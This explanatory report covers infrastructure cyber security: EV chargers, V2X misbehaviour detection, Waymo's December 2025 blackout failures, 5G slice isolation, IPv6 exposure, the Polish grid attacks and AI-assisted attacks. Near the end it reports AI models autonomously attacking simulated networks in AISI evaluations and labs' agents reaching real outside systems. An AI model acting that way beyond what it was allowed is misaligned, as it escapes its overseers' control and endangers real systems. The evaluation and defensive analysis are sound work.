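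These protections help only where operators use them. Szakály, Köhler and Martinovic tested 325 public fast chargers from 26 manufacturers in four European countries for *Current Affairs* (2024) and found that only 12% supported TLS. Newer chargers were more likely to support the 2014 standard, but TLS is optional in that standard, so even these chargers may lack it. Nasr and colleagues (2022) studied 16 software products for managing charging stations and reported flaws that outsiders could exploit over the internet. The first study examined the cable connection and the second examined the management system, and a charger can be secure in one but not the other.

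Encryption does not guarantee that charging continues, either. In *Brokenwire* (2023), Köhler and colleagues used radio interference to interrupt fast-charging sessions from up to 47 metres away. The interference did no lasting harm to the cars, but a driver had to unplug and reconnect to resume charging. This would matter more to an ambulance fleet that charges at one depot than to a household.

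#### Chargers and car systems at Pwn2Own

A certificate identifies a charger but does not show that its software is intact. At Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest, manufacturers and the security company Trend Micro let researchers attack real products for prizes. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants earned $1,047,000 for demonstrating 76 zero-days, which are flaws the manufacturer did not know about. They demonstrated 37 on the first day and 29 on the second, leaving ten for the third.

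The highest single award, $60,000, went to a team that compromised an Alpitronic fast charger through its charging connector, according to SecurityWeek (2026). Any passer-by can touch a public charger's connector, so operators cannot protect the charger by securing the network alone. On the third day, another team compromised the same model and ran the video game Doom on it. Other contestants compromised chargers from Autel, Phoenix Contact, ChargePoint and Grizzl-E.

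Contestants also compromised Tesla's entertainment system and Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system for cars. They did not demonstrate control of steering or brakes, which would also require getting past the gateway.

The total of 76 shows that skilled teams can still break into current chargers, but it does not measure how insecure the industry is, since contestants chose which products to attack and prepared for months. Trend Micro's *Discovering critical vulnerabilities across connected vehicles, EV chargers, and automotive systems* lists Tesla as a sponsor and Alpitronic as a partner, so at least some manufacturers support having their products tested this way. One compromised charger can threaten the whole fleet if all chargers of its type share a secret key, or if the operator's cloud accepts whatever a charger sends without checking it.

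### Why a signed V2X message can be false

V2X radio lets cars warn each other about hazards that a driver cannot see. Each car broadcasts its position, speed and direction up to ten times a second. A receiver cannot check each message with a server in time, so the sender signs it and attaches a certificate.

A certificate that never changed would let anyone with radio receivers follow a car around a city. The American design therefore gives each car 20 certificates a week, with no name on them, and the car switches between them. This protects privacy but also gives anyone who misuses a car 20 valid identities, which they could use to imitate a traffic jam.

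As with an authenticated meter reading, a valid signature does not prove that a message is true. A car will sign the wrong position if its satellite receiver is faulty or its owner has tampered with its sensors. If the message falsely reports a stationary car on a motorway, the cars behind may warn their drivers to brake unnecessarily.

Misbehaviour detection looks for such errors in the contents of signed messages. A car that reports a speed of 25 metres per second should move 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If its next message, a tenth of a second later, puts it 30 metres further on, at least one of these values is wrong. A car that adds the same 50 metres to every reported position passes this check because its false positions are consistent with each other, as in the attack on state estimation.

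Radio signal strength can expose the constant error because signals from nearby cars are usually stronger than those from distant ones. *Physical Layer Plausibility Checks for Misbehavior Detection in V2X Networks* (So, Petit and Starobinski, 2019) tested this idea on VeReMi, a public set of simulated traffic. The best check caught 83.7% of false messages, and 95.9% of its alarms were correct.

The second figure would be much lower on a real road. In VeReMi, between 10% and 30% of the vehicles are attackers. Assuming a fifth of the test messages were false, the check wrongly flagged about 0.9% of the honest ones. If only one in 1,000 messages on a real road were false, then out of 100,000 messages the check would catch 84 of the 100 false ones and raise about 890 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. At ten messages a second, an honest car would set off a false alarm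 roughly every 11 seconds.

A practical system therefore has to collect evidence over many messages, preferably from several receivers, before it acts. The usual design sends reports to a central authority, which can revoke a car's certificates. Revoking them too early would cut off honest cars, while waiting lets the false warnings continue. In the meantime, a receiving car can protect itself by braking automatically only when its own camera or radar confirms the hazard, but this loses some of the benefit of warnings about hazards its sensors cannot detect.

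### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Driverless taxis also connect to remote staff, who help when the software has low confidence in a decision. On 20 December 2025, that link became a bottleneck for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, although nobody had attacked it. According to Fortune (2025), a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Many traffic signals went dark.

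Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) reported when these requests began to accumulate in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) adds the city's records.

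| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark; cars cope without notable problems | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
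| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports | SFMTA |

A queue like this can grow quickly after hours of normal operation. In an invented example, remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and cars usually send ten. The staff can just keep up if requests double, but at 25 requests a minute the backlog grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to answer. The real cars were responding to a shared cause, as chargers on the same tariff do.

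Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in at most 64 cases. The count of 1,593 probably overstates the effect of dark signals, because Waymo says it includes stops in ordinary congestion. The city counted 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but this is probably too low because its staff were dealing with the emergency and did not record everything. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car, while the city documented at least four.

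Emergency staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor himself phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the streets.

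#### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the human checks, and the cars now rely on the blackout marking being correct.

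Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), so staff might have to move particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is poorly suited to that task, and adding staff would not solve the problem unless someone can see the whole jam.

The outage overloaded the remote link but did not disable it. An earthquake could also damage the mobile network, and then no remote assistant could answer. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules on backup remote operations.

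#### How California responded

The CPUC questioned Waymo at a conference in January 2026. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders. Waymo claimed that its figures on stops were confidential, then disclosed them three weeks later. It argued that the CPUC did not need to address the event in its rulemaking. San Francisco instead asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, joint exercises, and public data on where and how long cars stop. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that at a hearing in March, city supervisors showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars.

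The CPUC has not yet adopted the city's proposal. Commissioner Baker's draft *Track 1A Decision* (2026) covers exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on emergency planning. The commission can vote on the draft from 8 October 2026. Meanwhile, the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area.

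The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for the cars themselves, went further. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

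Three days later, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around the Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. The governor has since signed SB 1246, a law that will apply from July 2028 and penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* adds that companies must provide local technicians and tell authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure.

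The DMV's rule is better suited to a queue than the law's penalty, because the rule sets a limit on the company's response before a long blockage develops. But the rule requires the company to send an order, and a car surrounded by stationary traffic cannot carry it out.

### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

UN Regulation 155 covers the cyber security of vehicles and UN Regulation 156 covers their software updates. The European Union has required manufacturers to comply with both for all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not apply them, and its connected-vehicle rule restricts certain foreign suppliers.

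Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run a cyber security management system, a documented process for finding and reducing risks from design until after sale. An approval authority examines this process and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, protect against them and test the protection. An annex lists threats, including attacks on the manufacturer's servers, so the regulation would cover a weakness like Kia's. The manufacturer must also monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

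Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must protect updates against tampering and record which software each approved vehicle type uses. If an update fails, the car must return to its previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must also check whether an update changes anything the authority approved, and if so ask for approval again.

Both regulations leave the manufacturer to assess the risks and judge which remaining ones are acceptable. Regulation 155 calls for "appropriate and sufficient" testing and for vulnerabilities to be fixed within a "reasonable timeframe", but it doesn't specify how many tests or how many days. Neither regulation specifies how many years a car must receive security updates, although a car may stay on the road for 20.

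There is a good case for this flexibility, because a rule that named a particular encryption method or gateway design could be out of date before the car reached the market, and manufacturers know their own systems best. But two companies can assess the same risk differently and both receive approval, and outsiders cannot compare the assessments because they are confidential. The authority can challenge an assessment, but to do so it needs experts who understand the design as well as the manufacturer does.

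The regulations also approve vehicle types, not the services that operate them. A car could meet both regulations and still be stuck at a dark junction because too few people were available to respond to its request for help. In a January draft of its rules, California DMV (2026) defined a driverless car's cyber security more broadly, to include its communications, backend logistics and remote assistance systems.

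## What 5G and IPv6 change for infrastructure security

Robotaxis that need remote help and chargers that need a schedule both depend on a network that someone else runs. Increasingly, that network is 5G, the fifth generation of mobile technology, and its devices have addresses under IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Both standards fix old weaknesses, but they also remove some barriers that protected equipment more or less by accident. Operators who relied on those barriers have to replace them.

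### The parts of a 5G network

Phones, cars and meters connect by radio to base stations, which together form the radio network. The radio network connects to the core, which checks each subscriber's identity, sets up connections and passes data to the internet or to a company's own network. Earlier cores ran mostly on specialised equipment, while the 5G core is a set of programs that run on ordinary servers. One of these programs, the user plane function, carries customers' data. It separates each customer's traffic by sending it through a "tunnel", in which every packet has an outer label identifying its connection.

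Because the core is software, an operator can run several copies of it and divide the network into slices, which are logically separate parts with their own performance and security settings. A grid company might rent a slice with short delays for its substations while the public streams video on another. The operator can also shorten delays by running software close to the customer, which is called edge computing. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a server 500 km away adds at least 5 milliseconds to every round trip, while a server beside the base station adds almost nothing. However, the operator then has to guard many small sites instead of a few data centres.

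5G closed several security gaps in 4G. A fake 4G base station could make a phone send its permanent subscriber number unencrypted, which let an attacker track the phone. A 5G phone can encrypt that number with a key from its home operator. 4G also encrypted customers' data on the radio link but did not check whether anyone had altered it, and 5G adds that check. However, operators can leave both protections off, and a device generally loses them when it falls back to 4G or when a 5G radio network still uses a 4G core.

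The new weaknesses come mostly from the software. A 5G core that runs on ordinary servers shares their flaws, and customers who believe they have separate networks may be using the same machine.

### Why a slice is not a separate network

*Slice Isolation-as-a-Service* (Abdulghaffar and Matrawy, 2026), a draft circulated for comment, tested this on a small 5G network built from open-source software. The network had two slices for ordinary broadband and two for critical services. In one test, an attacker in a broadband slice flooded the network with 10,000 packets a second for a minute. In the other, the attacker tried to inject traffic into the tunnel of a customer in a different slice, who would receive unwanted data and have to pay for it. The researchers ran both tests with three degrees of sharing.

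| What the critical slices shared with the attacker | Packets lost, critical slices | Packets lost, other broadband slice | Injected traffic reached a critical slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs and machine | 30% | 67% | Yes |
| Machine only | 30% | 50% | Yes |
| Neither | 0% | 56% | No |

Running slices as separate programs on a shared machine did not protect the critical ones, because the flood exhausted the machine's processor and network connections before packets reached the right program. Delays rose from about 30 milliseconds to peaks of around 200, and file transfers stopped. Under the mobile standards, critical services should deliver 99.999% of packets. If a stop order were sent only once to 400,000 chargers over a flooded slice, about 120,000 would miss it.

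The 0% result needs some caution. Abdulghaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that all their 5G components ran on one physical server, so the separate machines were apparently virtual, each with its own share of that server. If so, the test shows that reserved capacity protects a slice, but not that a slice needs dedicated hardware. They also sent the flood straight into the core because their simulated radio link kept crashing under the load. Their software lacked the acceleration that commercial cores use. An attacker with a single phone might not achieve the same effect on a real network.

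Isolation also requires more processor capacity. In the researchers' planning model, ten slices needed about 1,400 MHz with isolation and just under 1,000 MHz without it. They suggest that operators sell isolation as an extra to customers who need it. So far, few operators offer complete slices commercially, partly because they have been slow to install 5G cores. A utility that buys a slice can still ask which programs, servers and links it shares, and with whom.

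### Apps that allocate radio capacity

A base station divides its radio capacity into physical resource blocks, small portions of frequency and time, and assigns them to devices. In a conventional base station, the manufacturer's software does this. Open radio networks (O-RAN) split the base station into parts with published interfaces and add a controller that can run apps from other companies. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) explains that such an app can guarantee more blocks to a slice that needs short delays, cap another slice, or stop new devices from joining one. In a demonstration in *xDevSM* (2026), an app capped one slice at 30% of the blocks. That slice's data rate fell at once, and another slice gained the capacity.

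Automatic allocation can break limits even without an attack. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) tested an app that moves blocks from slices with spare capacity to busy ones, using a fixed rule rather than one learned from data. The app reduced unmet demand by 12 to 33% compared with a static split. But over 276 rounds of allocation, the researchers' detector recorded 147 breaches of the limits for individual slices, 49 episodes in which the app allocated more than the shared total, and 11 in which allocations swung back and forth.

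Like learned grid forecasts, apps that learn from data are also vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen errors in their inputs. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) examines an app that recognises radio interference using a database that other apps on the same controller can change. The researchers wrote a malicious app that altered the data so that the first app would mistake a jammed signal for a normal one. According to *Rogue Cell* (2025), in an earlier testbed experiment with the same methods, even minimal alterations drastically reduced such an app's accuracy, which lowered the network's capacity and increased data loss.

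An attacker can also manipulate which network slice a device is assigned to. *Integrity Under Siege* (2025) reports a laboratory test in which a rogue base station did this and degraded service. The slice for time-critical services offered 200 Mbit/s with a delay of about 2 milliseconds, while the slice for simple connected devices offered 50 Mbit/s and tolerated a delay of 50 milliseconds. A protective relay assigned to the second slice would share a quarter of the capacity and might wait 25 times as long. Each slice had its own user plane function, but this separation does not protect a device assigned to the wrong slice.

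### The Polish plant and its private mobile network

Private access point names (APNs) are an older way for utilities to keep their devices off the public internet. An APN is the setting that determines which data network a SIM card joins, and a private APN connects it to a company's own network. Grid companies use private APNs to reach wind farms and substations.

On 29 December 2025, an intruder shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a combined heat and power plant in Poland that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Other attacks hit renewable energy sites and a larger plant in the country at the same time. Staff restored the smaller plant before any customer lost heat or electricity. Maintenance was under way that morning, so they at first blamed a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, investigated for more than three months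 and published its findings in August 2026 in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

The intruder reached the plant through a programmable logic controller with its own SIM card. The controller was on a private APN that the local grid company managed, and investigators ruled out exposure to the internet. The intruder entered the APN from a wind farm, whose cellular router had a SIM card for the same network.

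Several ordinary weaknesses made this possible. The wind farm's remote-access gateway accepted logins from the internet without two-factor authentication. The grid company had rules for how its own equipment connected to the cellular router, but none for the router's management interface. The APN let any device contact any other, and the plant's controller still had its factory password. In Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026), Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, refers to "infrastructure that was assumed to be isolated".

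That assumption was partly right, because the APN prevented strangers on the internet from contacting the controller directly. But other sites on the APN could also have internet connections, so an attacker could get in through the least protected site. If 200 sites share an APN and each independently has a 1% chance of a break-in during a year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

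Substations need to communicate with the grid company's control room but rarely with one another, so blocking traffic between them disrupts little and would have stopped this intruder at the wind farm. CERT Polska recommends this, and advises plants to treat an APN like the internet if they cannot control or check its security. Its surveys found the open configuration to be common in Poland, and it believes the same is true abroad. It does not state whether the network was 4G or 5G, but either would have carried the intruder's traffic because every device on the route had a valid SIM card.

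### Why IPv6 devices are hard to guess but possible to find

An internet address is a number that routers use to deliver data. IPv4 addresses, the older kind, have 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for all the devices now in use. IPv6 addresses have 128 digits. The first 64 usually identify a subnet, such as one home or one part of a substation's network, and the last 64 identify a device on it. About 47% of Google's users connected over IPv6 in February 2026, according to Google statistics cited in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

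Someone looking for devices on IPv4 can try every address in 72 minutes at a million addresses a second. A single IPv6 subnet has 2⁶⁴ addresses, so searching it at the same rate would take about 585,000 years.

IPv6's large address space protects a device from being found by scanning only if its address is random. Administrators often number equipment 1, 2, 3 because this is easy to remember. Some devices build the last 64 bits of their address from their network chip's 48-bit hardware number and 16 bits fixed by the standard. The first 24 bits of the hardware number identify the manufacturer, so anyone who knows them has only 24 bits left to guess. That leaves about 17 million possibilities, which take 17 seconds to search at a million addresses per second. Devices can avoid this by choosing random addresses, as most current phones and computers do.

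Many addresses are also public, for example because a domain name points to them. In *Unconsidered Installations* (2024), Dahlmanns, Heidenreich and colleagues combined lists of known addresses with programs that guess more from patterns in those lists. They found 6,658 services for connected devices, 5,890 of them from the lists alone. Nearly all were servers that exchange data with devices, and only eight used protocols typical of the devices themselves. The researchers could not estimate how many they had missed, so the low number does not prove that IPv6 keeps such devices hidden.

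Routers are easier to find because a router that receives a message for a nonexistent address behind it typically returns an error containing its own address. One message per subnet can therefore be enough, whatever the subnet's size. Xie and colleagues found 281.9 million routers and similar devices at the edge of networks in 73 countries and regions.

### Replacing an accidental barrier with a firewall

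Because IPv4 addresses are scarce, all the devices in a home or small site usually share one public address. The router translates between this address and the devices' private ones, and keeps a table of the exchanges those devices have started. If a message from outside matches no entry, the router has no device to deliver it to and drops it. Engineers introduced this network address translation to save addresses, but it also hides a badly configured charger or controller from anyone searching the internet.

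With IPv6, every device can have its own public address, so the router doesn't need to translate addresses. A firewall can restore the protection that translation provided by keeping a similar table and blocking incoming messages that no device on the network has requested. Unlike with translation, someone has to switch the firewall on and configure it correctly.

Many internet providers seem to be filtering traffic more tightly. Xie and colleagues revisited 15 address blocks in India, China and the United States that an earlier study had measured in 2021. The number of edge devices had risen from 52.7 million to 244.9 million, but the number offering an open web service on one common port had fallen from 3.5 million to 78,000. The number offering Telnet, an unencrypted remote login service, had fallen from 180,000 to 2,500. The researchers attribute these declines to tighter filtering, but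 they probed only part of each block the second time, which may explain some of the difference.

A control network can also carry IPv6 traffic without its owner knowing. Common operating systems enable IPv6 by default, and a device will normally accept an address from any machine on its local network that announces itself as an IPv6 router. If the site's firewall rules and monitoring cover only IPv4, an intruder can use IPv6 to move between devices without being blocked or recorded. Xie and colleagues cite a warning from the US National Security Agency that running both versions can give attackers more to target. The agency adds that tunnels used in the move to IPv6 can create unintended entry points. A site therefore needs equivalent rules and monitoring for both versions. A site that does not want IPv6 has to disable it on every device and check regularly that it stays off.

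### How much of the risk comes from the standards

Outsiders can reach a great deal of industrial equipment because it is connected to the internet. In *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) searched for 15 industrial protocols with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, and found 68,243 devices. Some were decoys set up by security researchers, and Shodan misses other devices, so the true number could be lower or higher. Many of the devices had outdated firmware with critical flaws that had been public for years. Modbus, one of the protocols, does not check who is sending a command. The count does not separate IPv4 from IPv6, but neither IPv6 nor 5G causes outdated firmware or a lack of sender checks.

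Comparisons between IPv4 and IPv6 support this. Dahlmanns and colleagues found that 39% of the IPv6 services they assessed had no access control, compared with 48% on IPv4. Only about 6% used encryption on either version. In the global survey by Xie and colleagues, North American networks had 2% of the edge devices but 52% of the exposed services. All of these devices used IPv6, so the difference probably comes from the equipment and how providers and owners configured it.

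With 5G, more of the risk lies in the network. A well-configured device can lose its connection because of another customer on the same server, or because an app acting on false information reassigns the device's capacity. The device's owner cannot fix either problem. So far the evidence for these failures comes from testbeds, whereas the intruder in the Polish case needed only a gateway with weak login checks, an open private network and a factory password.

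On this evidence, exposure, weak credentials and poor configuration account for most of the present risk, although nobody has measured the shares precisely. 5G's share will grow if utilities move grid protection or charging control onto network slices that use the same servers as public traffic.

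## What attacks have done so far, and what AI adds to them

Attackers have rarely managed to cut off electricity, and the two best-known outages they caused lasted six hours or less. On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at substations of three Ukrainian distribution companies, leaving about 225,000 customers without power for between one and six hours. On 17 December 2016, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. Both outages were short because the lines and transformers were intact and staff could close the breakers by hand. As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026).

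### Poland, 29 December 2025

On a day of frost and snowstorms in Poland, one attacker struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. An intruder also stopped a turbine that day at a separate, smaller plant.

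At the farms, the attacker damaged the controllers that carry measurements and commands between each farm's substation and the local grid company. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. The attacker also had enough access to interrupt generation. CERT Polska cites analyses showing that even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish power system at the time. This is plausible because Continental Europe's reserves cover a loss of 3 GW, and the farms would have to supply an average of 100 MW each to reach that, which would be a lot for onshore wind and solar farms in midwinter.

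Losing remote control still matters because a grid company that cannot reduce a farm's output has one fewer way to respond when a line overloads or the voltage rises. The attacker also changed settings on other devices, apparently to delay repairs.

An intruder had been exploring the large heat and power plant's network since March 2025, looking especially at industrial control systems. In December an attacker tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, on computers across the network. Security software blocked it, and CERT Polska reports no interruption to the heat supply. The investigators could not fully confirm that this attacker was the intruder from the spring.

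The farms had the same weak login checks and factory passwords that let the intruder into the smaller plant. Some controllers could check that new software carried the manufacturer's signature, but nobody had switched the check on. Non-default passwords protected some control computers, which the attacker failed to break into and left undamaged. Polish grid companies also usually require farms to communicate with them over simple serial links, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the grid company's network.

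#### Disputed attribution

CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely match those of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. The group has long been interested in energy companies, but this would be its first publicly known destructive attack. The wiper also has some similarities to the tools of Sandworm, the group that Western governments blame for the Ukrainian power cuts, but CERT Polska considers these similarities too general to establish whether Sandworm took part. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* still refers to suspected Sandworm attacks in Poland.

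Western governments link both groups to Russia, but to different intelligence services. The dispute is therefore more about how many Russia-linked groups are now willing to destroy equipment than about which country was responsible.

### The attacks of summer 2026

Officials have confirmed little about the attacks of July and August 2026, but the press has reported much more. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* and SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* cover attacks on American water systems. Help Net Security covers the shutdown of a British power plant. On 19 August, five American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, published a warning about industrial controllers, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026).

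| Event | What officials have stated | What rests on press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Water systems in Minnesota, July | The US government suspects Iran-backed groups of attacks on municipal water systems | The attack hit operational technology at 30 community systems |
| British power plant, July | A cyber incident affected a "small-scale energy generator", according to the energy minister Michael Shanks | The plant was offline for four days; the hackers were Iranian; national supply did not noticeably suffer |
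| Siemens controllers in the US, August | Unnamed attackers are exploring and testing controllers with AI-generated scripts | The attackers are Iranian |

The evidence for the last cell is weak. Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* first attributes the activity to Iranian hackers, then says the agencies did not specify its origin. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* infers a likely link to the attacks on water systems. That inference has some basis, since ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Advisory on AI-Generated Attacks on Siemens PLCs* says the agencies warned in April that Iran-affiliated groups had tampered with another manufacturer's controllers, and the agencies later extended that warning to Siemens. But nobody has published evidence that the same people were behind the activity in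 August.

The agencies do not report any disruption in the August advisory either. They believe the attackers are learning how particular sites and controller models work in order to cause disruption later. The advisory is therefore evidence of preparation and intent, whereas the British incident had an actual, though small, effect.

### What AI has contributed to real attacks

In the two best-documented cases, AI wrote code for human attackers. The August advisory describes scripts that can read and change a controller's data and that look like ordinary monitoring software. The agencies write that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to produce such tools, but they give no measurements. The scripts rely on public information, freely available software and known weaknesses, so a trained engineer could have written them without AI. The main change is probably that more people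 can write such scripts, and can write them faster.

In the Polish case, the attacker used a different wiper at the manufacturing company. CERT Polska believes a language model wrote at least its central function, partly because it contained nonsensical comments. The function was apparently meant to destroy files quickly, but it was much slower than simply overwriting them. In its report, CERT Polska does not connect AI with the damage at the wind and solar farms.

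Both cases fit a prediction by Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA. She told Axios that an AI-enabled attack was more likely to be "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics" than a new kind of exploitation.

Familiar tactics can do more damage when they take less work. If AI cuts the preparation for one site from ten days to one, the same team can try ten times as many sites, but the defenders at each site gain no extra time. John Watters, the head of a security company, told SC Media that a typical small water utility has one IT employee, who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. The most effective measure for such a utility is to disconnect its controllers from the internet, which blocks scripts sent over the internet, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

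### How far AI models get on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much of an attack a model can carry out by itself. It gives models access to simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and directs them to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, and the early ones involve ordinary IT.

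In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to take over the whole office network. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete the industrial range because it got stuck in the IT part, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage.

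A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). CyberScoop gives the figure for GPT-5.5 on the office network.

| Model | Took over the office network | Completed the industrial range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
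| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from three to six could be chance. The success on the industrial range is more informative because it shows that a model can now move from a network's office side to its industrial side and finish the task there, at least in a simulation.

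AISI says its ranges are easier to attack than real networks because nobody is defending them, they lack common security tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Such tools can make a difference, as they did at the large Polish plant, where security software blocked the wiper after months of intrusion. Because its ranges have these limits, AISI concludes only that the April model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. Its next ranges will include active monitoring and real-time response.

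Because the ranges lack defenders, they represent a large grid company poorly but a water utility with a single IT employee fairly well. The results may also understate what the models can do, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, and performance was still improving at that limit. During tests in 2026, laboratories' own AI agents also reached real outside systems, including in an attack that the Center for AI Safety covered in its newsletter.

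Causing a blackout is much harder than completing a cyber range, because real control systems operate physical equipment with its own protection and an attacker has to know how the grid will respond. The simulations of connected appliances showed that a disturbance can black out one model grid but cause only limited load shedding on another.

### What a 100-billion-dollar attack would take

AI developers and governments want to decide in advance which model abilities should trigger extra safeguards. One candidate is the ability to help someone cause $100 billion in economic damage by attacking the US power grid. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that such an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption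 as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

GovAI considered two ways to do this: physically damaging critical equipment, or triggering a cascading blackout and then preventing recovery. It found no single technical step that only AI could carry out. The main obstacle appears to be operational capacity, because the attacker would have to coordinate many different skills across dozens to hundreds of targets.

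#### Checking the numbers

The comparison below supports the factor of 10,000. It is in person-hours, the number of people without power multiplied by the hours they were without it. For Ukraine, the assumptions are an average outage of three hours and 2.5 people per customer.

| Event | People without power | Duration | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 560,000 | 3 hours on average | 1.7 million |
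| Iberian blackout, 2025 (not an attack) | About 50 million | Up to 16 hours | At most 800 million |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 1 week | 17 billion |

The economic estimate also looks reasonable. It implies a loss of about $143 per person per day. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year with 340 million people, or about $240 per person per day, so GovAI's figure is about 60% of normal output in the affected area. The loss should be below 100% because some businesses have generators and others can make up lost production later.

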